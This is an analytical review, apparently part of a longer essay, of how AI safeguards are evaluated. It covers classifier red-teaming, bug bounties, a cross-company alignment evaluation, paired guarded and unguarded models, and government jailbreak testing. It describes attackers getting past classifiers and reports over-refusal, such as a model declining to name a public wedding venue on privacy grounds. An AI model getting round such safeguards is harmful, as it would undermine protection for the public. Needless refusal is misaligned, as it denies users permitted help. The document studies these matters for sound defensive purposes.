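The team kept only attempts that worked on a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not harmless, so the 14% does not mean that the trained model complied with 86% of dangerous requests in general. All 5,681 attempts also targeted the same ten questions, so they are weaker evidence about other questions than one might expect from their number.

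Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in 5,000, though sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. At 0.38 points, a service with a million conversations a day would have 3,800 extra refusals daily. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Wider coverage also seems to produce more false positives, since similar classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

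The paper's other well-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and estimates that about 183 took an active part, for more than 3,000 hours in all. No submitted attack got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, but the prototype also refused about 44% of real traffic. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on the later system, which did not go through those 3,000 hours of attacks, though a quick reading of the abstract could suggest that one system produced both results.

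Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against several versions of the model.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | about 16% |
| With harmlessness training | about 14% |
| With harmlessness training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| With harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training appears to contribute only two points here because the attackers wrote these prompts for a system with both defences and had already reworded their questions to get past the training. It would look stronger against ordinary harmful requests. The rewording also explains the low success rate against the unprotected model, since a heavily reworded question is often no longer a request for anything dangerous.

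The table also lacks a base model without preference training and a helpful-only model with classifiers. The second would show what harmlessness training adds once classifiers are in place. The classifiers were trained on data about the subjects tested, while harmlessness training covers many others, so the results can't show which treatment makes better use of the same data.

Testing the whole system revealed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One attack seemed to work on every question because of an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after a classifier had flagged the answer.

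### Later attacks and a cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round of attacks on the 2025 design, with the classifiers run at a practical setting that refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. In 695,000 queries, attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. The prototype probably owed a good deal of its earlier success to its high refusal rate.

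The team then tried a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the old system's rate per query. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in four. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old one and Claude Opus 4 for the new one. However, the team set both systems to refuse the same share of the public conversations, so the new one's lower rate did not come from refusing more.

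The final version works in two stages to save computation. The first stage uses very little computation to check the model's internal activations on all traffic, and it passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that labelled conversations without blocking them.

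Cunningham and colleagues report that this version needs 40 times less computation than their own improved classifier, which needed about 50% more than the 2025 design. If the two ratios can be combined, this version needs about 27 times less than the 2025 design. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares different samples of traffic, and the first figure covers chemical weapons only.

A system may be insecure even if participants in a bounty program fail to break it. No participant found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question from an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the program did find universal attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

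A successful attack may also produce a worse answer than the unguarded model would give. The team tested Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had defeated the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A test that only counts whether the system complied would not measure this loss of accuracy, which is part of the protection.

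### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models and, for comparison, on their own. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day.

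Both companies relaxed some external safety filters on their APIs because they would have interrupted the tests. They also tested models through the API instead of finished products such as ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters. The exercise therefore comes closer to comparing trained models than most tests of commercial systems do. But some filtering may have remained, and the results do not measure what the filters would have stopped. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards they did not test may block much of the misuse they observed.

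The models differed most clearly in how they handled uncertain facts. Without search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. Abstaining only when likely to be wrong should raise this ratio, so either the Claude models knew less than o3 or they often abstained on questions they would have answered correctly. Some refusals were clearly mistakes. For example, Sonnet 4 declined, on privacy grounds, to name the venue of a public figure's widely reported wedding.

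Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error would be, but much of the difference between them would disappear in a product with search. OpenAI notes that current models with browsing answer these questions so well that the benchmark is almost trivial. Access to an external source of facts would then matter more than how each company trained its model to handle uncertainty.

Claude models do not refuse more often in every test. In Anthropic's tests, which used extreme scenarios instead of factual questions, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4%, while Sonnet 4's rate was below 1%.

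GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than the Claude models, but o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most measures. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, and a version of it played the user. Any bias of the judge towards its own family would have favoured Claude, so o3's good result is more credible than a win for Claude would have been. However, Anthropic ran its own models without extended reasoning in these conversations, which put them at a disadvantage to o3, a reasoning model.

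OpenAI tested Claude on some prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude's strong results on those prompts do not show how it would fare against testers looking for its own weaknesses. Automatic grading also distorted at least one result, since Claude caught up with o3 in one jailbreak test after OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors.

Both companies caution readers about the limits of their results. OpenAI says the comparison is not "apples-to-apples", warns against sweeping claims and notes that deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use. Bowman and colleagues offer broad impressions instead of precise comparisons, partly because they knew their own models better and had more access to them.

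### One set of weights under two names

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in pairs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is open to everyone and has additional classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. The company published matched results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Configuration | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
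|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5 with the system prompt of the Claude app | 98.51% | 0.49% |

The first two rows differ by no more than their margins of error, so the classifiers had no measurable effect on this test. This is unsurprising, because the test covers general misuse while the classifiers target a few specialised subjects.

The fallback can also hide the classifiers' false positives. If a harmless question triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 may answer it, and the test then records no refusal even though the user got an answer from a weaker model. A matched test of such a system needs to count needless fallbacks as well as refusals.

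The system prompt had a larger effect. It cut the share of harmful responses from 3.06% to 1.49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from almost zero to about 0.5%. Anthropic also changed the system prompt to deal with most of the new model's lapses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it plans to address them in the training of later models. Developers may therefore use an external change as a quick repair for a fault they intend to fix by training.

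The comparison is less direct for cybersecurity, where the classifiers matter most. ExploitBench measures how many of 16 steps a model completes towards exploiting known flaws in a browser engine. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. Anthropic gives no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, but concludes that it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers flag a run.

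That is only an estimate, though a reasonable one. The classifiers fired after an average of 27 turns, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from the work the stronger model had done by then. Running the guarded system to the end of each task and scoring the result would give a direct measurement.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that this pair also has identical weights. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted users, and Anthropic planned to do the same for cybersecurity soon after. Yet the card's description of its evaluations states that Mythos 5.1 has no safeguards. Most likely, the name covers both the unguarded model used in the tests and the partly guarded version that customers receive. If so, a test result for "Mythos 5.1" may not describe what a vetted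 customer would see.

Comparing the two generations would also mix the effects of a new model with those of new classifiers, and an outsider who saw only Fable 5.1's answers could not separate the two. Fable 5.1's classifiers let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, and they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The underlying model also changed. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score barely changed.

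### Testing the model and its safeguards separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the same pair of systems in two parts. Its results appear in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI tested the model's abilities on early versions of Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. With the classifiers on, a block might have ended the test before it revealed much about those abilities. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

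AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5 to test its safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a method that got the model to answer single harmful questions about cybersecurity. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably for a complete one. AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

The first part measures how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the second measures how hard it is to make them fail. Neither measures how much the safeguards reduce completed attacks, which would require testing the same attackers on the same tasks with and without the safeguards.

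AISI's results also show the limits of testing with a fixed list of attacks. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and it complied with none of the harmful single questions about cybersecurity. AISI used a new method and got answers to such questions within hours. A 0% compliance rate under known attacks is therefore poor evidence of how a model would respond to an attacker who can adapt. AISI warns that the hours and days its attacks took do not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with others, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

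Anthropic's public bounty program had received about 100,000 attempts by early June. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task, but those attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A private program on Fable 5 had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants had no API access, so they could not use highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A determined attacker might be able to do both.

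Outside testers can find faults that a company misses, but only the company can give them a version with the classifiers off. A researcher with an ordinary account can test Fable 5 but cannot repeat the test on Mythos 5. Most of the evidence about what the classifiers add therefore comes from the company that sells them.

### GOV.UK Chat

Most organisations that deploy a chatbot did not train its model, and they may have little time for experiments. *Output guardrails* (2024) describes why the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, decided to check each answer before showing it to the user. Attacks by testers had exposed problems that the team did not think it could solve by changing the prompt.

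The team considered three ways to do this: several separate checks by a language model, one combined check, and a fine-tuned model. It chose a combined check by GPT-4o after each answer because, in early tests, this was accurate and used less computation and time than several checks or the team's preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The deadline for a live pilot also influenced the decision.

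The team would not fine-tune a model, so, according to the record, "no evidence based comparison will be available". Fine-tuning would still not have allowed a comparison between external correction and preference training, because the team planned to train on synthetic questions and answers, not on people's preferences.

The team also postponed measuring the false-positive rate. Because the pilot was closed to the public, the team accepted that some inappropriate answers would get through. It could have measured false positives without any fine-tuning by running the check on every pilot answer without blocking any, then having people review all the flagged answers and a sample of the others. That would have shown what the guardrail added to the existing system, but not whether a trained model would have done better.
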